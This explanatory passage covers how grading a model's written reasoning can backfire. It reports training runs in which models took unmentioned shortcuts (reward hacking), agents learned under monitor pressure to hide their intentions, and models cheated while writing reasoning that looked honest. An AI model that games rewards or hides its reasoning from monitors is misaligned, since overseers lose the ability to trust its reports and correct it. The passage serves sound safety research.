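A model can also respond to step grading by changing what it writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

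Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, the model's use of words associated with such shortcuts fell by 61%, so anyone looking only at the written reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model took shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

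This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a similar Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run.

*CoT Monitoring* reports a 2025 OpenAI experiment in which a second model read an agent's reasoning to detect cheating on coding tasks. This monitor could detect cheating much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. OpenAI then deliberately added it to the reward used to train agents. Light training pressure produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but under strong pressure the agents learned to hide their intentions.

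Misleading reasoning can also arise when no one grades the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that cheated while their written reasoning was about genuinely solving the problem. This happened when training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, possibly because ordinary-looking reasoning kept that penalty low.

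For process supervision, the consequences depend on what the written steps are for. A proof is valid or invalid regardless of how the model found it, so a reliable checker can safely reward its steps. But when people read a model's reasoning to find out why it acted as it did, rewarding particular steps makes the model more likely to write them whether or not they reflect how it reached its answer. Better labels would not solve this, because even a perfect judge of the text could not see how the model reached its answer.

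Developers can reduce the risk by grading the finished solution but not the preliminary reasoning. When DeepSeek trained R1 for helpfulness, it scored only the final summary to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but it graded the reasoning too when training for harmlessness.
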